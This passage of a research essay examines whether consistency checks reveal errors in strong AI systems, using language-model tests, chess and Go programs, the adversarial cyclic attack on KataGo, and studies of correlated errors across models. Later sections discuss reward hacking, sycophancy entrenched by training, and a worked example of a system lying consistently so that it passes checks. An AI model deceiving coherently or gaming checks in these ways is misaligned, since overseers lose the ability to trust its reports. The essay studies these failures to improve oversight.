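| Accuracy of the largest | 4.2% | 65.2% | 94.2% | 92.5% |

From the second-smallest model to the largest, instability fell by nearly half on school mathematics, by a third on misconceptions and by a quarter on obscure facts, where the models knew least. The smallest model's instability on obscure facts was low even though it got none of them right, because its answers to about 92% of the questions received the same grade whatever the wording.

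These figures measure sensitivity to wording, which averaging reduces, so they are weak evidence of persistent incoherence. On the two factual collections, the researchers graded answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A model that gave two different wrong dates would count as stable, so the true rates of contradiction about obscure facts could be higher.

*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) also found that fragile beliefs tended to be about obscure and difficult facts, although another language model rated how obscure and difficult the facts were.

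On logically reworded questions, the largest improvement was on the variation that the smaller model failed most often, which is the reverse of the concentrated pattern. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 sets of five questions, each with one base question and four logical variations. One variation replaces "if it is raining, the ground is wet" with "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". GPT-5.4-mini failed on 27.6% of these and GPT-5.4 on 6.2%. On double negatives, failures fell only from 15.4% to 6.9%, and on sentences rewritten in the passive voice both models failed 1.3% of the time.

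GPT-5.4's failures were still highly concentrated. It failed 47 of the 350 sets, and 25 of those were among the 50 sets about nested negation. Setting reasoning to high reduced these 25 failures to 3, but failures on questions about "all" and "some" rose from 4 to 40, and the total stayed at 47. GPT-5.4 had begun to answer "cannot be determined" when the information given did determine the answer. Gu and Chen count a set as consistent only if all five answers are correct, so a model that wrongly gave this answer to all five questions would fail the set without contradicting itself. Their counts for each variation show that at most 5 of the 40 sets could have failed this way, so at least 35 contained a real contradiction.

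## Inconsistencies in superhuman chess and Go programs

A lack of capability could explain the remaining contradictions in language models, which still do some tasks worse than people, but not the inconsistencies in chess and Go programs, which play better than any human. The Korea Times reported in *Humans strike back* (2026) that the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the program KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. But he had a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. In *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Son quotes him as saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

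### Chess positions that should have equal values

Fluri and colleagues applied their consistency checks to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. Leela combines a neural network with a tree search, which explores possible continuations one position, or node, at a time. Leela gives each position a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). If draws were impossible, a difference of 0.5 in value would correspond to a difference of 25 percentage points in the chance of winning.

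The researchers let Leela search 400 nodes per position, enough for superhuman play, and compared its evaluations of positions that should have the same value. For example, rotating the board doesn't change a position's value if there are no pawns and neither player can castle, because the other pieces move the same way in every direction.

| Check | What the researchers did | Positions | Values differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
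|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Rotated or reflected a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | Played the move Leela considered best | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | Played the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | Gave each player the other's position | 400,000 | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |

Leela was consistent on most positions, but about 180 of the 200,000 boards (0.09%) showed a large contradiction. The symmetry check was also harder to pass than the others. The researchers generated its boards at random, compared each with seven rotated or reflected versions, and kept the largest difference. The other checks used positions from master-level games and compared two values at a time.

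Some of the failures could lose a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela put Black's chance at 0%. The move was a blunder that gave White an opportunity for checkmate.

Random sampling can miss the worst failures, so Fluri and colleagues also searched for them with a genetic algorithm. It started with 1,000 random boards, selected those whose values changed most when rotated by 180 degrees, and produced new boards by swapping and moving their pieces. With Leela searching 1,600 nodes, the first run found differences above 0.75 on 0.09% of 50,000 boards (about 45), compared with 0.01% for random sampling, although some of the 45 may be variations on the same failure. The algorithm found fewer differences above 0.05 than random sampling did, which makes sense because it selected for large ones.

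### Equal strength, unequal consistency

Stockfish, another superhuman chess program, failed all four kinds of check too. It can evaluate positions with a neural network or with an older formula based on features that human experts designed. Fluri and colleagues gave each version enough search to match Leela's playing strength, then tested the older version again with less search:

| Version of Stockfish | Nodes searched | Playing strength | Mirroring differences above 0.25 | Symmetry differences above 0.25 |
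|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 81,000 | Equal to Leela | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Older formula | 4,100,000 | Equal to Leela | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Older formula | 81,000 | Much weaker | 4.5% | 12.4% |

The first two versions play equally well, but the one with the neural network failed about three times as often. The first and third failed the mirroring check about equally often, although the first would win most games between them. Playing strength alone therefore doesn't determine how consistent a program is. With more search, the older formula did better on both checks, and Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that search matters more for consistency than a well-trained evaluation. Stockfish's rates can't be compared with Leela's, because Stockfish reports a certain win when a win is only very likely.

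### How much search would remove the failures

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search to see how consistency changes with strength. When search increased eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, the share of positions with differences above 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 6.5%, a factor of 3. Larger differences became rarer even faster, by a factor of up to 6.6. Plotted against search on logarithmic scales, the failures lay close to a straight line, which is the sign of a power law.

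Under a power law, multiplying the search by m divides the failures by mᵏ for some constant k. If eight times more search divides them by 3, then k = ln 3 / ln 8 ≈ 0.53. If it divides them by 6.6, k ≈ 0.91. Dividing the failures by 100 requires

m = 100^(1/k),

which is about 6,100 in the first case and 160 in the second. Starting from 400 nodes, Leela would need between 64,000 and 2.4 million nodes per position.

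These figures are rough, partly because the published percentages are rounded. The factor of 6.6 comes from a fall from 0.2% to 0.03%, but the unrounded factor could be anywhere between about 4 and 10. How fast inconsistencies fall also seems to depend on the check. Going from 400 to 1,600 nodes reduced differences above 0.1 only from 6.1% to 3.8% for symmetries, but from 2.6% to 1.0% for recommended moves. Extending the trend for symmetries would put the required increase at about 700,000 times, although a trend based on two points is weak evidence.

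The law could also break down outside the measured range. Failures could fall faster than it predicts, because once a search reaches a forced checkmate on every relevant line, the program's values are exact and the contradictions disappear. Failures could fall more slowly if the network rates a crucial move so poorly that the search rarely explores it.

The researchers varied only the amount of search. A different network or training method could reduce failures without extra search, or increase them. There is even less reason to expect the same law for language models. A chess program's search follows the exact rules of the game, so looking further ahead gives it reliable information, whereas a language model's longer reasoning can contain new mistakes.

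### Beating KataGo without playing well

Leela's largest contradictions were rare, but an opponent that searches for a rare failure can make it frequent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, to search for such failures in KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network to predict its replies.

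The first adversary learned to get KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass too early and end the game while behind. After the researchers added a rule that prevented this, a second adversary found what they call the cyclic attack. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't detect the danger.

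This adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo searching 4,096 nodes per move, which the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best human players. Yet amateurs could beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from its game records and beat a KataGo program even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Shin, who relied on solid territorial play, needed to receive a two-stone head start, although he faced a later version.

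More search protected KataGo much less than the chess results might suggest. With about 2,400 times as much search, at 10 million nodes per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games. If its losses had followed the power law from chess, they would have fallen by a factor of at least 60. The chess measure counts contradictions on ordinary positions, while the Go measure counts losses to an opponent trained to exploit a weakness. Because of this difference, a low failure rate on ordinary positions is weak evidence about the worst case.

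### Defences against the attack

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced the kind of network that KataGo uses, a convolutional network, with a transformer. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

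| Defence | How the new adversary won | Its win rate | Nodes searched by the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions (network from December 2023) | Lured the defender into giving away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Training on cyclic positions (network from May 2024) | Captured a larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Captured a ring around a very small group | 42% | 65,536 |
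| Transformer | Captured a ring on a crowded board | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences worked well against the attacks they were designed for. After nine rounds, for example, the defended program beat all the earlier adversaries. But each new adversary found a variation that still worked, usually with much less computation than the defender's training. Human players find the rings much alike and about equally easy to defend against. The programs seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea behind them.

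The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary beat the nine-round program in 81% of games when the program searched 512 nodes, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers greatly reduced the cyclic attack's success rate, which had averaged about 70%. Tseng and colleagues describe that network as more robust but still vulnerable.

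Since the transformer was vulnerable too, they suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against a copy of itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so it may never have to defend against an attack that exploits them.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) examines self-play in two simpler games, Connect Four and Chomp, where researchers can calculate perfect play. It concludes that "superhuman play is not the same as perfect play". The study counts positions that a player should have lost but went on to win in self-play. These wins are misleading training data because the network learns to evaluate positions from game results. If both sides overlook the winning reply, the network learns that a lost position is good.

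### Lost games and failed checks

A program can lose a game just because its opponent is better, and the loss doesn't show which move or evaluation was wrong. A failed consistency check narrows the error down to a few answers and doesn't require an opponent or a finished game. However, the error may not affect the outcome of a game. If Leela values a position at 0.9 and its mirror image at 0.6, it may still choose the winning move in both.

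KataGo's defeats involve both kinds of failure. Wang and colleagues found that it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, then suddenly predicted a loss, often just one move before the adversary captured its ring. This collapse is a contradiction because the true value of a position already assumes the opponent's best reply, so an opponent's move can't reduce it. Either the confident evaluation or the later one was wrong, or KataGo played a bad move in between.

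Before the collapse, however, KataGo's evaluations mostly agreed with each other. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that KataGo can remain confident for many moves after its position has become hopeless. A tester comparing its evaluations before and after each move would have found nothing wrong during that time, because the same error affected all of them. The adversary could expose the error because the rules of Go eventually determine who has won.

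Consistency checks and adversarial attacks can therefore reveal different faults. Rotating the board could expose a mistake that never affects a game. A program that misjudges a ring of stones in the same way in every orientation would pass this check but still lose to an attack that exploits the error.

### How far the comparison with language models goes

In one respect, game programs are better evidence about coherence than language models. A language model may contradict itself because it learned from people who disagree, or because it takes on different characters in different contexts. Neither explanation applies to Leela or KataGo, because they learn to predict the results of games, and each position has a single true value. Their contradictions show that superhuman skill and a single consistent target are not enough to make a system fully coherent.

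This fits the argument that reinforcement learning removes only the contradictions that reduce reward. Training a program on its own games does little to make it consistent about positions that rarely arise in them. Boards without pawns are rare in master-level games, and the adversary wins by steering KataGo into positions that sensible players would avoid.

Game programs also have an advantage over language models in that their software contains the exact rules, so they can't attempt an illegal move. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested models that had to learn chess from sequences of moves, as a language model would. When the researchers chose the preceding moves to cause errors, the models made several kinds of mistakes, including trying to move pieces that did not exist.

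Developers can also build a game's symmetries into a program. If the program evaluates a board in all eight orientations and averages the results, every orientation gets the same value, though not necessarily the right one. KataGo by default averages its network's move preferences over the symmetries of the board, and it still loses to the cyclic attack. The equivalent for a language model would be to average its answers over every way of asking a question, which is impossible because nobody can list them all.

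Researchers disagree somewhat about what the Go results imply for other systems. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easiest places to make a system robust, because the programs are far better than people, they already train by competing, and an opponent has only a limited set of moves. If robustness is this hard in Go, they expect it to be harder in open-ended tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. If self-play is the cause, language models that learn mainly from human writing may not share this weakness, since that writing comes from many people with different blind spots.

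## What consistency checks can show about superhuman systems

KataGo's evaluations could agree with each other for many moves after its position was lost, so comparing them would have wrongly reassured a tester. To rely on consistency checks for stronger systems, a tester has to predict how many violations the checks will find and, separately, how much a pass or a failure will reveal about the remaining errors. Violations may become rare because a system has become accurate or because its errors now agree with each other.

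### Two systems with the same accuracy

A simple model separates these possibilities. Suppose the evidence supports a probability p for event A. Asked about A and not-A in separate conversations, a system answers

a = p + c + e₁ and b = (1 − p) − c + e₂.

The shared error c raises one answer by exactly as much as it lowers the other. The separate errors e₁ and e₂ each affect only one answer. Adding the two answers gives

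a + b − 1 = e₁ + e₂.

The shared error cancels, so the negation check detects only separate errors, however large c is.

Suppose the three errors vary independently from question to question, following bell curves centred on zero. Their standard deviations, σc for the shared error and σe for each separate one, measure their typical sizes. The typical error of an answer is then √(σc² + σe²) and the typical violation is √2 × σe. The share of error variance that comes from separate errors, and so is visible to the check, is σe² / (σc² + σe²). The table compares a weak system with two stronger ones, a "tidy" system whose remaining error is mostly shared and a "scattered" system whose remaining error is mostly separate:

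| System | Shared error | Separate error | Typical violation | Typical total error | Visible share | Pairs that miss a total of 1 by over 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.141 | 0.112 | 80% | 48% |
| Tidy | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.041 | 6% | Almost none |
| Scattered | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 98% | 8% |

The tidy system's violations are ten times smaller than the weak system's, but its total error is only 2.7 times smaller. The scattered system is about as accurate as the tidy one, but its violations are four times as large. A system's accuracy therefore isn't enough to tell whether consistency checks on it are still informative. A tester who ranked the two strong systems by their violations would infer a large difference in accuracy when there is almost none.

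A pass is also more informative about the scattered system's accuracy than the tidy system's. When a pair of answers sums to exactly 1, the separate errors must cancel, and the typical error of each answer falls to √(σc² + σe²/2). Among pairs that pass, the scattered system's typical error falls from 0.040 to 0.029, while the tidy system's stays at about 0.041. Even with no shared error, a perfect pass can lower the typical error by at most 29%, because separate errors sometimes cancel by chance.

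In any system, a consistency violation of 0.1 proves that the errors in the two answers total at least 0.1. But a system that keeps its answers consistent almost never produces a violation, so the checks rarely reveal its errors.

### Which errors fall faster

There are reasons to expect strong systems to be consistent. Averaging several answers removes errors that vary between attempts, but not errors the attempts share. Reasoning can lead a model to consider a question together with its negation and answer both from the same estimate. But a false claim that appears throughout the training text will shift both answers, and neither averaging nor reasoning in this way will correct it.

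Other improvements mainly reduce shared error. For example, a forecaster with a search engine can use recent polls to correct an outdated view of an election that had distorted its answers about both a candidate's victory and defeat. But searching for reasons the candidate will win may return different articles than searching for reasons the candidate will lose, which adds separate error to each answer.

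The most direct evidence of shared error within one model comes from asking it the same question repeatedly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions about quantities that can only be estimated. It split each error into the model's average error on that question and the individual answer's deviation from that average. For the median model, the average error accounted for 91% of the variance. Combining thirty answers therefore reduced the error by only 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the answers had been independent and right on average.

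Their experiment with debate also shows that agreement can increase without accuracy improving. When copies of a model read each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the error that all the copies shared barely changed.

A negation check can still expose errors that a model repeats on every attempt, so the 91% is not the invisible share in the table. The models were also small, and the software sampled their answers at a low temperature, which limits how much the answers could vary.

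Comparing related answers comes closer to what the table requires. In the tests by Potash, GPT-6.1 Sol led Claude Haiku 5.5 by much more in coherence than in accuracy. This resembles the move from the weak system to the tidy one, although the two models come from different companies.

*Three Ceilings* (2026), an economics paper about markets for expert services, assumes that separate error falls faster than common error as capability grows. It calls this assumption empirical and supports it with studies of errors that different models share. Those studies don't measure the shared error in the table.

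### Errors that different models share

Two models can make identical errors and both fail a consistency check. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.5 for an event, and both models give 0.6 to the event and 0.6 to its negation, their errors are the same, but each model's probabilities sum to 1.2 instead of 1. Two models can also pass this check while making opposite errors. If one gives 0.7 to the event and 0.3 to its negation, and the other gives 0.3 and 0.7, each is coherent, and a tester would find the mistake only by comparing the models.

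A second model can therefore reveal an error that a consistency check misses only if it doesn't share that error. Errors shared between models are weaker evidence about whether one model's answers share an error, because that depends on the cause. If several models learned the same false claim, each will probably answer both a question and its negation in line with that claim, so the check will miss the error. But if the models all say yes too often, each will contradict itself and the check will catch it.

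Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are after allowing for the fact that accurate models agree often anyway. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the questions. If they actually agree on 91%, they have achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance:

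(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

The researchers' measure extends this to several options and uses the models' probabilities. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

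*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler measure. On one collection of exam questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

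Some of this agreement may reflect the questions more than the models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that raw agreement depends on how attractive a particular wrong option is. Errors in the answer key would also increase agreement, because every model that gave the right answer would be marked as making the same mistake. As models improve, questions with wrong answer keys make up a growing share of their apparent errors.

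Later studies with newer models also find that models share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), language models judged which of two responses was better. The errors of frontier models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as between models in Google's Gemini family. The correlation between a frontier model and an open one was only 0.07. A weaker judge could therefore contribute more independent evidence than another strong one, although it also makes more mistakes of its own.

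*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that an average correlation can greatly understate how often all the models in a pool fail on the same question. In a pool of 15 frontier models, the average correlation implied that all of them would be wrong on about one question in 900, but they were all wrong on 16 of 480, or one in 30. Comparing the models' answers could not have supplied the right answer to any of those 16 questions.

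Comparing models can also fail when some of them are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%.

Evidence from forecasting is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 568 questions, compared with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But when errors are measured against outcomes, they can be correlated even if the forecasters share no mistakes. Suppose two forecasters predict a series of fair coin flips, and each independently strays from 0.5 by about 0.1. Both are too low by roughly 0.5 when a coin lands heads,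 and too high by roughly 0.5 when it lands tails. Their errors have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96 because they are measured against the same flips. The human figures come from a separate source, so the comparison may not account for this effect equally on both sides.

A second model still adds some independent information. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that when reviewing work, separate sessions of the same model shared 52% to 62% of the problems they found, while different models shared 37% to 46%. In experiments by Fortuna and Bertalanič, the errors in single answers had a correlation of 0.91 when the answers came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. A team of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of one model, but no mixed team was significantly better than a team of copies of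 the most accurate model.

### When a check becomes a training target

Training a model to pass a check can turn separate errors into shared ones. Suppose the evidence supports 0.3 for an event and 0.7 for its negation, and a model gives 0.6 to both. Training could make the pair consistent in several ways:

| Answers after training | Violation | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 (unchanged) | 0.2 | 0.10 |
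| 0.5 and 0.5 (splitting the difference) | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 (keeping the first answer) | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 (keeping the second answer) | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 (learning the right answer) | 0 | 0 |

A reward for passing the negation check is the same for the last four rows. If the weak system in the earlier table learned to estimate the probability of A as before and subtract it from 1 to get the probability of not-A, its violations would disappear, but its typical error would stay at 0.112. If it instead averaged its direct estimate of A with the one implied by its estimate of not-A, the error would fall to 0.087. In both cases, the check would no longer detect any of the remaining error. A model could also learn to pass by rarely committing to an answer, as the larger Qwen model did on logic problems.

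Prompting is an easy way to preview the effects of such training. Fluri and colleagues note that developers can train only on a finite list of checks, so they wanted to know whether improving on one check improves the others. Telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question improved its consistency only on the negation check. They also told it to rewrite each question in a standard form before answering, so that its answers to paraphrases would agree, but strong violations of the paraphrase check rose from 12.5% to 14.4%, partly because GPT-4 did not rewrite different versions of a question in the same way.

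Paleka and colleagues built software to correct a forecaster's inconsistencies. It reliably helped only on the checks it targeted, and it does not guarantee consistency even on those. For example, a forecaster might give three paraphrases of the same question probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. If the software adjusts each of the first two by comparing it with the next, they become about 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree.

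Rewarding agreement in reinforcement learning can reduce accuracy. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded models for answers consistent with their own other answers. At first they improved about as much as models trained on the correct answers, but they could later learn to maximize consistency at the expense of correctness, which risked a collapse in performance. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same pattern when a model's own evaluations supplied the reward. After long training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that passed its evaluations.

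The effect of consistency training on a fault seems to depend on how stable the fault is. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to have particular faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The method that Irpan and colleagues used to match a model's internal states reduced reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task) by 55 percentage points on average, but increased sycophancy by 19 points.

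Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking was easy to disrupt because it took many forms, whereas sycophantic answers mostly followed the same pattern of praise and agreement. On this account, the training removed errors that varied and reinforced errors that were already shared. Irpan and colleagues had reduced sycophancy with the same method, but their models usually answered the plain questions without flattery, so the training spread good answers instead of bad ones.

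The explanation is incomplete. Training the models on their own answers, without selecting for consistency, suppressed reward hacking about as often as the methods that chose or refined answers. Those methods increased sycophancy by an average of 20 points in pretrained Llama models, but not in versions already trained to follow instructions. The experiments also measured behavior, so they support the shared-error model only by analogy.

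### Consistent deception

A system that misreports its beliefs can keep its reports consistent by changing one belief and working out the consequences. Suppose a system privately gives a valve a 0.5 chance of being faulty, and gives a leak a probability of 0.38 if the valve is faulty and 0.02 if it isn't. Its probability of a leak is therefore 0.20. To hide the danger, it reports only a 0.01 chance that the valve is faulty and calculates everything else from that:

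| Question | Private belief | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Is the valve faulty? | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Will there be a leak if it is faulty? | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Will there be a leak if it is sound? | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Will there be a leak? | 0.20 | 0.024 |
| If there is a leak, was the valve faulty? | 0.95 | 0.16 |

The reports pass the total probability check, since 0.01 × 0.38 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 0.024, and they satisfy Bayes' rule apart from rounding. The false report about the valve acts as a shared error that the system chose.

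Fluri and colleagues suggest using consistency checks to catch lies. They assume that a system can stay consistent more easily if it tells the truth. This is plausible for systems that lie clumsily. To stay consistent, a liar has to recognize every question that bears on the lie and work out a false answer that fits, and in separate conversations it can't look up what it said before. But a more capable system should be better at working out the consequences of a premise, and copies of one model might follow the same policy without communicating. Consistency checks could therefore become less effective at catching lies as capability grows.

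*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, concedes that this would not guarantee honesty. A model could become consistent by following a coherent but unfaithful policy, and a stable model of itself might help it anticipate oversight. There is little evidence about whether this happens. Africa and Mani expect goal-directed deception to be one of the stable faults but did not test this.

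Even an honest forecaster may have several consistent answers to choose from if people act on its forecasts. Suppose a trusted system publishes the chance of a run on a bank. If it publishes 5%, customers stay calm and the chance is 5%. If it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 90%. Both forecasts are correct once published, and each can be part of a consistent set of answers. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't account for this.

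### Finding the errors that remain

New checks help when a system has learned to pass the old ones. A developer can train on some checks and hold out others for testing. If the system improves on the first set but not the second, the improvement was narrow. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random for each question during training, or having a second system generate checks that it expects the forecaster to fail. Both make it harder to learn a trick for one rule. The held-out checks still have to differ in substance from the training checks. If a developer trains on negation, a reworded version such as "Will A fail to happen?" tests almost nothing new.

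Longer chains of questions can reveal some shared errors. If a forecaster overestimates an event's probability when asked directly but not when asked about its possible causes, the direct estimate will disagree with the one calculated from the causes, even though the forecaster's probabilities for the event and its negation sum to 1. Potash found this pattern in frontier models, which nearly always passed simple checks and failed mainly when they had to reason through a hidden fact.

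Dividing a question into more parts also lets small errors in the same direction add up, as in the election with ten candidates. But if a system wrongly moves a probability of 0.2 from one candidate to another, the probabilities still sum to 1, so the check misses the error. A chain of questions can expose false but completely coherent answers only if it reaches a fact that the tester knows. Longer chains also make it harder for people to verify that the questions are related as intended. Fluri and colleagues mainly used rules without exceptions, but they expect that testers of better models may need rules that allow exceptions and would then have to examine each apparent failure.

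Adversarial search looks for the pairs most likely to conflict, which random sampling may never reach. Besides the chess experiments, Fluri and colleagues tested a small language model that predicted whether the facts of a legal case showed a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact changed the model's prediction only when the prediction was already close. They then paraphrased the fact that the model's internal attention scores ranked as most important. This flipped half of the model's predictions of no violation.

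The benefit of searching depends on whether a system makes rare, large separate errors. If the tidy system's errors followed bell curves, even the worst of a million random pairs would miss a total of 1 by only about 0.07. Leela's rare blunders suggest that real errors are sometimes more extreme, so a search would probably find more. But it would not reveal errors that leave the answers in agreement.

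Outcomes don't come from the system, so they can reveal shared errors, including consistent lies. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 consistency checks built from 900 questions about events up to 2028. Testers can measure forecasters' consistency now and, once the outcomes are known, see whether those with smaller violations were more accurate. Known answers can also help during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, including them for 1% to 10% of the prompts prevented the collapse in accuracy.

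Detecting a small error shared across many forecasts takes many outcomes. Suppose a system overestimates the chance of every close election by 0.04. With n results, chance alone typically moves the observed frequency by about 0.5/√n, so a tester would need around 600 elections for the error to be twice the size of that variation. If the system overestimated some elections and underestimated others, the errors would cancel in the average, and the tester would have to know how to group the elections to find them. Short-term forecasts can be checked soonest, but a system that has proved accurate about next year may still have a shared error in its forecasts about 2035.
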